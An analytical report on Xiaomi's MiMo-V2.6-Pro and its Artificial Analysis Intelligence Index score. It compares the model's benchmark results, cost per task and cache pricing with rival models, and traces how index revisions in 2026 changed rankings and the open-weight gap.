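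Most of Grok 4.7's improvement came from Terminal-Bench, in which the model does technical jobs from a command line. Its score on that test more than doubled, which added about two points to the index. AA-Briefcase added almost one more, and GDPval-AA added a little. These gains make about three points, while the total rose by between one and three, allowing for rounding, so Grok 4.7 gained little or nothing overall on the other tests. SpaceXAI says it concentrated the model's training on long tasks, which fits these results.

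SpaceXAI's figures only approximate Artificial Analysis' own. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% according to SpaceXAI and 52.0% according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and 39.9%, and Grok 4.6 scored 20.3% and 17.2%. These differences of three to six percentage points go in both directions and are about as large as the sampling error of a test with 66 tasks. They change a total by at most 0.6 points, so they do not affect the conclusion about Grok 4.7.

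Terminal-Bench also separates the proprietary models more than any other test with published results for several of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Grok 4.6 scored 17.2%, which accounts for 4.2 of the nine index points between their totals. The test also accounts for most of the gap that had opened between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol since August. Grok 4.6 had scored 88% on the easier Terminal-Bench 2.1, in line with the leading models, but on version 4.0 it was almost 23 percentage points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of 2.3 index points.

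AutomationBench-AA, the test of office routines across several applications, matters much less. Grok 4.6 scored 66.7% in an earlier run than the one in the table, and GLM-5.3 scored 62.2%. The test has 657 tasks, so the gap is probably real, but it is worth only 0.2 index points. GLM-5.3 still finished ahead of Grok 4.6 overall, so it must have earned at least a point more on the other nine tests. Kimi K3 scored 53% in July, then the best result of any model. If that figure still held in September, Kimi K3 earned about half an index point less than GLM-5.3 on this test.

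Grok 4.7 scored about seven points below Claude Fable 5.1 on the index. By SpaceXAI's figures, it was only 21 Elo points behind on AA-Briefcase and 40 behind on GDPval-AA. Those two tests make up a quarter of the index but contributed less than 0.4 points to the gap. Terminal-Bench contributed between 1.4 and 2 points, and the remaining four or five came from tests such as SciCode, GDP.pdf, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. A customer who wants a model only for office projects would find the two much closer than they are on the index as a whole.

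GPT-6 Astra leads the index together with Claude Fable 5.1, but SpaceXAI lists Astra's GDPval rating as 1542, well below Grok 4.7's 1695. Artificial Analysis notes that Fable did better than Astra on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA.

### Where MiMo-V2.6-Pro's lead could come from

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's total does not show which tests earned its points, but its rivals' results and the tests' weights limit the possibilities. It finished about 2.6 points ahead of Grok 4.6. A perfect score on AutomationBench-AA would have added only 1.65 points to Grok 4.6's total, and a perfect score on AA-LCR, the test of reasoning across long documents, would have added 0.95. Unless MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored almost perfectly on both, some of its lead came from other tests.

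Grok 4.6 missed the most points on Terminal-Bench, GDP.pdf and CritPt. It scored below 20% on each and earned 5.4 of the 30 points available. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro matched Grok 4.7 on Terminal-Bench, that would account for about two points of its 2.6-point lead over Grok 4.6. Beating Grok 4.6 by nine percentage points on each of the three tests would account for the whole lead.

The lead over GLM-5.3 was smaller, between 0.8 and 1.8 points, and a difference on any one of the ten tests could have produced it. That difference would be 8 to 18 percentage points on a test with a weight of 10%, or roughly 110 to 240 Elo points on AA-Briefcase.

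MiMo-V2.6-Pro, unlike GLM-5.3, accepts images, which could help it on GDP.pdf, AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, worth 35 points together. But Grok 4.6 also accepts images and passed only 17.2% of the GDP.pdf tasks, so image input does not guarantee a good result.

新智元 writes that MiMo-V2.6-Pro is comparable to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most agent tests. This describes agent tests in general, and a model can do well on some and badly on others, as Grok 4.6's results on AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench show. If the claim also held for the four agent tests in the index, counting Terminal-Bench, the model's whole deficit of 4.4 points to Claude Opus 5 would come from the other six tests, which cover scientific coding, factual knowledge, long documents and expert questions.

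### Real gaps and near ties

The gap between two models' scores has a sampling error of about one index point. The estimates below use that figure and allow for rounding in the rivals' scores.

| Rival | MiMo-V2.6-Pro's position | Chance that MiMo-V2.6-Pro is the stronger on this kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.4 points behind | Under 0.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1.2 to 2.2 points behind | 1–12% |
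| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2 to 1.2 points behind | 12–43% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.2 points behind to 0.8 ahead | 43–80% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.8 to 1.8 points ahead | 80–97% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.8 to 2.8 points ahead | 97% or more |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8 to 4.8 points ahead | Over 99.9% |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro was clearly weaker on these tests than the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. It was clearly stronger than GLM-5.3-Flash and every model ranked below that, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 and both DeepSeek models. Its lead over Grok 4.6 is probably real. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3 scored so close to it that a different selection of tasks could plausibly have changed whether they ranked above or below it.

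MiMo-V2.6-Pro's first place among open-weight models is less certain than it would be if GLM-5.3 were the only rival, because it also had to beat Kimi K3. If Kimi K3's score was near the top of its possible range, the three models were practically level. On average, the leader of such a close group has had some luck with which tasks were chosen, so its true lead is probably smaller than the measured one.

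The rankings depend on the choice of tests as well as the choice of tasks. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of the index in which new or revised tests make up 65% of the score. It named GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, not MiMo-V2.6-Pro, as the leading open-weight models on that version.

The tie with Grok 4.7 drew the most attention at launch because the two models came out on the same day. 新智元 quotes an AI blogger known as Chubby, who first praised Grok 4.7 and then called MiMo-V2.6-Pro "better" and much cheaper. The index supports the claim that MiMo-V2.6-Pro is much cheaper, but not that it is better. Grok 4.7's score of 46 is rounded and could be anything from 45.5 to just under 46.5, so either model could have the higher unrounded score. About 18.5 of Grok 4.7's points came from AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench, and a model with different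 strengths could reach the same total, so the tie doesn't mean the two models are interchangeable.

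## What it costs to reach the score

MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost an average of $0.13 per task on the Intelligence Index. 新智元 puts Grok 4.7, which reached the same score, at $3.74 per task, almost 30 times as much. SpaceXAI's list prices per token are roughly five to seven times Xiaomi's, which explains only part of the gap. The rest comes from the number of tokens each model uses and the discount each company gives on text its model has already processed.

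### How Artificial Analysis computes cost per task

For each test, Artificial Analysis multiplies the tokens a model used by their list prices. It counts new input, input written to a cache, input read back from the cache, reasoning and answers separately, because these can have different prices. It then divides each test's cost by the number of tasks and averages the results using the weights of the index:

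cost per task = sum over all tests of: weight × (cost of the test ÷ number of tasks)

With these weights, long agent tasks affect the overall cost per task much more than short questions do. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, for example, each have a weight of 15%. If a model costs $0.60 to run on each AA-Briefcase task and half a cent on each AA-Omniscience question, AA-Briefcase adds 9 cents to the overall cost per task and AA-Omniscience adds less than a tenth of a cent.

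The token counts come from the companies that serve the models. Artificial Analysis uses live measurements of how often a service finds repeated text in its cache, so a published cost can change even if nobody reruns the tests. The published cost includes failed attempts but not the cost of checking the model's work.

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task is a better measure than cost per token, since models differ in how many tokens they need. Grok 4.7, for example, has the same prices as Grok 4.6, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, but it writes far more per task. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that this roughly doubled the cost per task at the highest effort setting.

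### Score against cost

The table lists costs from versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 of the index. The figures for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, come from Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Multiple of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 26 | $0.05 | 0.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | $0.13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 | 1.4 |
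| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | $2.49 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 (second-hand figure) | 46 | $3.74 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 | 59 |

Xiaomi advertises that foreign models of equal intelligence cost 20 to 60 times as much as its MiMo-V2.6 models, according to IT之家. GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1 each cost that many times as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but only Grok 4.7 had the same score. Another foreign model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost only 1.4 times as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, though it scored eight points lower.

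Xiaomi kept the V2.5 series' token prices for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but the new model costs about two and a half times as much per task as MiMo-V2.5-Pro. It must therefore use more tokens or have less of its input cached.

Artificial Analysis also plots score against cost and draws a line through the models on the Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model both scores higher and costs less. The cost axis is logarithmic, as Willison notes about an August chart, so models that look close together can differ severalfold in cost.

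When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, shortly before Xiaomi's release, the frontier included all five effort settings of GPT-6 Astra, along with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. GLM-5.3-Flash's place there meant that every model with a higher score cost more than $0.25 per task. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored higher and cost $0.13, so it joined the frontier and pushed GLM-5.3-Flash off. Grok 4.7, released the same day as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, was far too expensive to change this.

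The announcement does not give costs for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but the same reasoning sets a minimum for both. They scored higher than GLM-5.3-Flash, so each must have cost more than $0.25 per task, which is about twice MiMo-V2.6-Pro's cost.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's cost was also low on the coding test FrontierCode 1.1, where Artificial Analysis measured $0.18 per task and the model was again on the frontier.

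A model on the frontier may not be the best choice for every customer. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $7.50 more per task than MiMo-V2.6-Pro. If Fable succeeded on ten more tasks in every hundred, each additional success would cost $75. That would be too much for sorting emails, but worth paying for a financial model that an analyst would otherwise spend a day repairing.

### Why the cache discount matters so much

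Xiaomi charges $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. The medians for large open-weight models are $0.30 and $1.13, so neither price is unusually low. The model is inexpensive to use because Xiaomi discounts cached input by 99%, which cuts the price of repeated text to less than half a cent per million tokens.

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so at every step an agent's software resends the instructions and all earlier actions and results. The model computes intermediate values for each token it reads. If the service stores these values, it can reuse them when the next request begins with the same text.

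Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and works for 50 steps. At each step the model writes 800 tokens and a tool returns 1,600. The history grows to 130,000 tokens, in line with the average of 110,000 to 150,000 that Franzen reports for the model's training tasks. Over the 50 steps, the agent sends 3.44 million tokens of input, of which only 127,600 are new.

| | Tokens | Xiaomi's prices, no cache discount | Xiaomi's prices, 99% discount | Grok 4.7's prices, 75% discount |
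|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 127,600 | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.255 |
| Repeated input | 3,312,400 | $1.441 | $0.014 | $1.656 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.035 | $0.035 | $0.240 |
| Total | 3,480,000 | $1.53 | $0.10 | $2.15 |

Without the discount, the task would cost about 15 times as much, and repeated input would account for 94% of the bill. Real agent work is similarly heavy on input. Artificial Analysis reports that Grok 4.6 used 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens on a later version of the index.

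The last column assumes that Grok 4.7 kept Grok 4.6's 75% cache discount along with its token prices. On that assumption, a task that uses the same number of tokens costs about 20 times as much with Grok 4.7 as with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Grok 4.7 also produces long outputs, so 新智元's figure of $3.74 is plausible.

Kimi K3 would be expensive for the same reason. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed*, on the price-comparison site ModelIndex, lists 26 companies that offered the model in early October. The three with the lowest input prices charged $0.22 to $0.45 per million tokens of cached input, and the example task would cost roughly $1.40 to $2.20 with them.

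Xiaomi's low price depends on the cache, which supplies 96% of the input in the example. If that share fell to 80%, the task would cost $0.35 instead of $0.10. The share can fall when an agent rewrites or shortens its history, or waits so long between steps that the service deletes the stored results.

The model's design probably helps Xiaomi offer such a large discount. Only 10 of its 70 layers use the whole context, so for a long task the service stores about a seventh of the data it would need if all 70 did.

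### Token use and speed

MiMo-V2.6-Pro generated 140 million tokens to complete the index, about the median for its class. At Xiaomi's price, that output cost about $122. At the $50 per million output tokens that SpaceXAI lists for Claude Fable 5.1, the same number of tokens would cost $7,000.

Artificial Analysis' page for the model lists its speed as 51.3 tokens per second, below the class average of 67. Franzen, who also cites Artificial Analysis, reported about 134 on launch day. The model would need 13 minutes to write the 40,000 tokens in the example above at the lower speed and 5 minutes at the higher one, not counting the time its tools take.

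The reason for the difference is unknown. Artificial Analysis normally measures current models every six hours, so the two figures may come from different measurements. Xiaomi's servers may also have slowed down as more customers arrived.

The normal speed appears to be about 50 tokens per second, judging by Xiaomi's claims about the faster UltraSpeed version. 新智元 reports that UltraSpeed usually produces 500 tokens per second, with peaks of 1,000, at three times the price. Those speeds are 10 and 20 times a base of 50, which would explain why reports of the speed-up differ.

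MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs little per task but is slow. In December, on version 5.0.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Xiaomi* listed it at $0.26 and 36.1 minutes per task. Grok 4.6 took 12.8 minutes per task on version 5 but cost $4.68. MiMo-V2.6-Flash's average token price is about a third of Pro's, but it cost half as much as Pro per task and took 61.6 minutes, which suggests that it uses more tokens for the same work.

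### Other hosts

Because the weights are public, other companies can run MiMo-V2.6-Pro and set their own prices. In early November, the host PrimaLabs charged $4.00 per million input tokens and $8.00 per million output tokens, about nine times Xiaomi's prices, according to ModelIndex's *PrimaLabs API Pricing*. The lowest input price elsewhere was $0.348 per million tokens, a fifth below Xiaomi's.

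A host with a lower list price can still cost more if it doesn't discount cached input. At $0.348 without a cache discount, the input for the example task would cost $1.20, more than ten times what Xiaomi charges for the whole task. Customers who run agents should compare hosts' cache prices first.

Hosts also differ in what they deliver, as ModelIndex's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* shows for the smaller model. In early December, Xiaomi served Flash at 29 tokens per second. The host Featherless reached 563 and charged less than half as much as Xiaomi for new input, but about four times as much for cached input. Another host, Darkbloom, offered a context window of only 66,000 tokens, too short for the example task. It also stored the parameters in a more compressed format, which can change a model's answers.

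### Running the model oneself

Self-hosting MiMo-V2.6-Pro requires hardware that can hold its weights, which take up 1,020 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. PrimaLabs uses that format for the model, and Doubleword's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* lists it for the equally large predecessor.

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 100 for the stored results of ongoing tasks after the weights are loaded. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the space for the weights, so four chips might be enough, with less room for long histories.

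Rents for such chips vary, but at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the eight-chip server would cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day. Xiaomi would run about 230 of the example tasks for $24, so the rented server would have to complete about 230 tasks every hour to match that price. It would need to write about 2,500 tokens per second in total, equivalent to about 50 agents working around the clock at the speed Artificial Analysis measured. A company with only 100 such tasks a day would pay $576 a day for the server, compared with about $10 at Xiaomi.

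Running the model privately therefore saves money only with heavy, steady use. But Franzen points out that some businesses face restrictions on using servers in China, so they can't use Xiaomi's own service. They have to compare the cost of their own server with the prices of hosts elsewhere. At PrimaLabs' rates, even with a 99% cache discount, the server would pay for itself with only about a ninth as many tasks.

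## How scores and ranks change between versions of the index

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46 comes from version 4.3.2 of the index, which Artificial Analysis used for less than two months. The company replaces tests as models improve, so the same model's score can change by ten points or more between versions. The 2026 revisions show how much a model's score and rank depend on which tests the index includes.

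| Model | 3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3.2 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 66 | 41 | – | – | – | – |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | – | 49 | – | – | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | – | 54 | 42 | 26 | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | – | – | – | – | 46 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 54 | 43 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | – | 52 | 44 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 60 | 55 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 57 | 44 | – | – |
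| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 59 | 47 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 60 | 50 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | – | 44 | 45 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 53 | 53 | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | – | – | 55 | 46 |

Artificial Analysis's score for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi's April flagship, fell by more than half, from 54 in April to 42 in June and 26 in September.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46 in September placed it between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 57 and 59 on version 4.1, so a model with similar strengths would have scored roughly 58 on that version. Equal scores on different versions can also reflect very different abilities. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5.0, but it had scored 55 on version 4.3.2, nine points more than MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

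### What Artificial Analysis changed in 2026

The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions between January and November.

| Version | Date | Removed | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench, 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | 𝜏³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
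| 4.1.1 | 6 August | – | New grader models |
| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 𝜏³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 4.3.1 | September | – | New judge models |
| 4.3.2 | September | – | Elo ratings recalculated |
| 5.0 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, new editions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience |
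| 5.0.1 | November | – | CritPt regraded |

Artificial Analysis most often removed a test because it was saturated, meaning the best models scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated them. In January the company dropped a multiple-choice knowledge exam (MMLU-Pro), a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025) and a collection of programming puzzles (LiveCodeBench). VentureBeat reported that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. On the tests that remained, the top score was only 51, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Saturation also led the company to remove IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, in June and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, in September.

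The June revision also moved the index towards agent work. Artificial Analysis gave half the total weight to three agent tests: GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and 𝜏³-Banking.

The index changed faster in September, when Artificial Analysis brought forward parts of version 5 on 4 September and again on 7 September. It said it had held back changes to keep the index stable while companies launched major models, but that the best models were now improving too fast to wait for the full version. It also wanted to make the index harder to game. Tests with private questions or answers rose from about 20% of the index's weight in June to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0.

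Versions 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 kept the same tests and changed only how Artificial Analysis compares pieces of office work. For version 4.3.2, it adopted a rating method that allows for differences in the judges' reliability. The effect on totals was small. GLM-5.3, for example, rose from 44 to 45.

By the end of October, none of the ten tests in January's version 4.0 was still in the index in its original form.

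### The open-weight order before Xiaomi's release

Revisions to the index had already changed Xiaomi's rank once. In April, MiMo-V2.5-Pro shared first place among open-weight models with Kimi K2.6, two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On version 4.1 in June, it came fourth, two points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro. MiniMax M3, which ranked above it, was new to the comparison, but the other two models above it had been level with or behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro on the old tests.

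GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 still led the open-weight models after the September revisions, tied at 44 on version 4.3, according to a post by Artificial Analysis on X. For Kimi K3, that score is in the middle of the range that its rivals' scores allow. Two weeks later, it was one or two points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro, unless the recalculated Elo ratings had raised Kimi K3's score much more than GLM-5.3's.

Further down, the order did change. In mid-August, Willison noted that GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's light proprietary model, scored 52, one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. On version 4.3, Luna scored 38 and the DeepSeek model 36. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 in August, the same as Kimi K3 at its July release, but was two points behind Kimi K3 on version 4.3.

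Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 16 points, Kimi K3 lost 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12. These results don't suggest that the new tests favoured Xiaomi.

### Version 5.0

Version 5.0 has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the score. The table shows the leader on each test when Artificial Analysis introduced the version.

| Category | Test | Weight | Leader | Result |
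|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Elo 1812 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
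| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 (scale −100 to 100) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 private tasks in real open-source projects. The model's changes are graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks, which the model carries out from a command line. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

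Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. The change of tests reversed the order of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been two points ahead on version 4.3.2 but was 11 points behind on version 5.0.

The new and revised tests account for almost all of this. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% against 34%) is worth 4.4 index points. Its leads on HLE-Diamond (64% against 37%) and CritPt (72% at high effort, against 45%) are worth 2.7 each. GPT-6 Astra scored 42% on FrontierCode. The highest open-weight score there was 28%, from a DeepSeek model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored no higher, so GPT-6 Astra gained at least 2.1 points on that test. Kimi K3.1 Pro made up 0.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the index.

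Artificial Analysis gave no score for MiMo-V2.6-Pro when it introduced version 5.0. The two leading models with published weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, scored 32 each. If the company had already tested MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the new version, the model scored at most 32 and no longer led GLM-5.3. The same limit applies to Kimi K3. But the company may not have tested either model yet. On 2 November, Raschka (2026) found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that have Artificial Analysis pages.

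The September order therefore changed for the models with known scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about six points behind GLM-5.3 on version 4.3.2 but level with it on version 5.0. An update explains some of that rise, since the suffix 1017 probably refers to a release on 17 October.

Open-weight models generally did poorly on the new tests, and most of those tested scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Claude Haiku 5.5, the lightest of Anthropic's current models, scored 36 on the index, higher than any open-weight model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting.

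### How long the first place lasted

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 32 days after Xiaomi's release. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with about 3 trillion parameters. It scored 55 on version 4.3.2, well above MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46, but Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 4 November. MiMo-V2.6-Pro therefore kept its lead among open-weights models for the time being. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* at first listed the new model as proprietary, in fourth place among 215 models in its price class.

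MiMo-V2.6-Pro lost first place either on 27 October, when the index switched to version 5.0, or on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, depending on whether Artificial Analysis had already run MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the new tests. Xiaomi would have led for 36 or 44 days. DeepSeek's October update could have ended that run slightly earlier, although Xiaomi was still advertising its lead on 20 October.

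Kimi K3.1 Pro did not replace MiMo-V2.6-Pro as a cheap model. It cost $2.11 per task on version 4.3.2, about 16 times as much.

### The gap between open-weight and proprietary models

The distance between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one seems to swing widely over the year.

| Date | Version | Best open-weight model | Best proprietary model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
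| 16 June | 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 | 12 |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | – | – | 3 |
| 7 September | 4.3 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 9 |
| 21 September | 4.3.2 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 46 | Claude Fable 5.1, 53 | 7 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 32 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 26 |
| Early December | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 11–12 |

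The June row leaves out Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 but was unavailable at the time. The 1 September figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the December figure comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

New models caused some of these changes. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model on version 5.0 fell from 26 points to 12 in one day. Other changes came only from revisions to the tests. GPT-5.5 led MiMo-V2.5-Pro by 6 points on version 4.0 and by 13 on version 4.1. Claude Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 3 points on version 4.1 to 6 on version 4.3. The clearest example is Artificial Analysis's direct comparison of the versions in October, which put the best open-weight model, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 points behind the leader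 on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0.

The same difference in ability produces a different gap in points on each version of the index, because easy questions that both models solve shrink the gap. CritPt had 70 physics questions, and for the new edition Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose one model can solve those 30 and 20 of the other 40, while a weaker model can solve the 30 and 10 of the other 40. On the full set they score 71% and 57%, a gap of 14 percentage points. On the remaining 40 questions the same models score 50% and 25%, a gap of 25 points, or 1.75 times as large.

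The April totals hid differences of this kind. Open-weight models were only six points behind overall, but the three best of them scored 4–12% on CritPt, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5, and 43–46% on Terminal-Bench Hard, compared with 61%. Later versions of the index replaced easier tests with harder ones, so differences like these counted for more.

Another possible cause is the move to private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. But privacy cannot fully explain the gap in version 5.0, which was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. Terminal-Bench-Science was new, though, so developers had had little time to prepare for it.

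Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that an average can hide a very different result on a single test. He bet that a small gap on the index reflected the index itself more than open-weight models catching up. The October results support him. He also expected open-weight models to stay close in coding, and the evidence for that is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the best open-weight model on FrontierCode was 18 percentage points behind the leader.

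### A scale for comparing models over time

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index to compare models released years apart. Its *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart open-weight against proprietary models over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

The Progress Index relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, from all the results at once. In a common form, the chance that a model solves a question is:

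chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1, two models with abilities of 1 and 2 succeed on 95% and 98% of questions with a difficulty of −2, a gap of 3 percentage points. At a difficulty of 1.5, they succeed on 38% and 62%, a gap of 24 points. The gap between average percentages therefore depends on how hard the questions are, while the method gives a difference in ability of 1 in both cases. Models that have taken both old and new tests link the two sets, so a new test does not require a new scale.

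The method still reduces each model to a single estimate of ability, which cannot show how uneven its results are across tests. In version 5.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result of any model on one test but little more than half the leader's result on two others.

Because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index to measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days. Each major open-weight model's gap is the number of days between the first time a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

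| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grew to 93 only because another 29 days had passed.

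By this measure the gap shrank, although it grew on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader on version 4.1 when it was released in July, and its weights came out 95 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on version 5.0, but only 64 days behind. The larger gap in points is therefore poor evidence that open-weight models fell further behind during the autumn.

Measuring the lag in days has its own weakness, because the result depends on when proprietary companies release models. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, only 14 points less than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Claude Fable 5, the first proprietary model to reach Ergo's level, came out 12 weeks before Claude Fable 5.1, so Ergo's lag on 3 December was 177 days. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

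Other measures give similar lags. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

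## What other tests and users' votes found

On 15 October 2026, Xiaomi publicised MiMo-V2.6-Pro's results on four other tests. It credited them to Artificial Analysis and to Arena, a company that lets people use many AI models on its website and ranks the models on the outcome. Among open-weight models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro came first on three of the tests and second on the fourth. None of the four was part of version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, so they covered different tasks. Design Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on the designs they produce, had already ranked the model in September.

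| Test | Basis of the ranking | Result | Rank among open-weight models | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Changes to real software projects | 45% | 1 | – |
| Cyber Index | Finding and fixing security flaws | 56 | 1 | – |
| Agent Arena | Real users' sessions | +3.74% (later figure) | 1 on 15 October | – |
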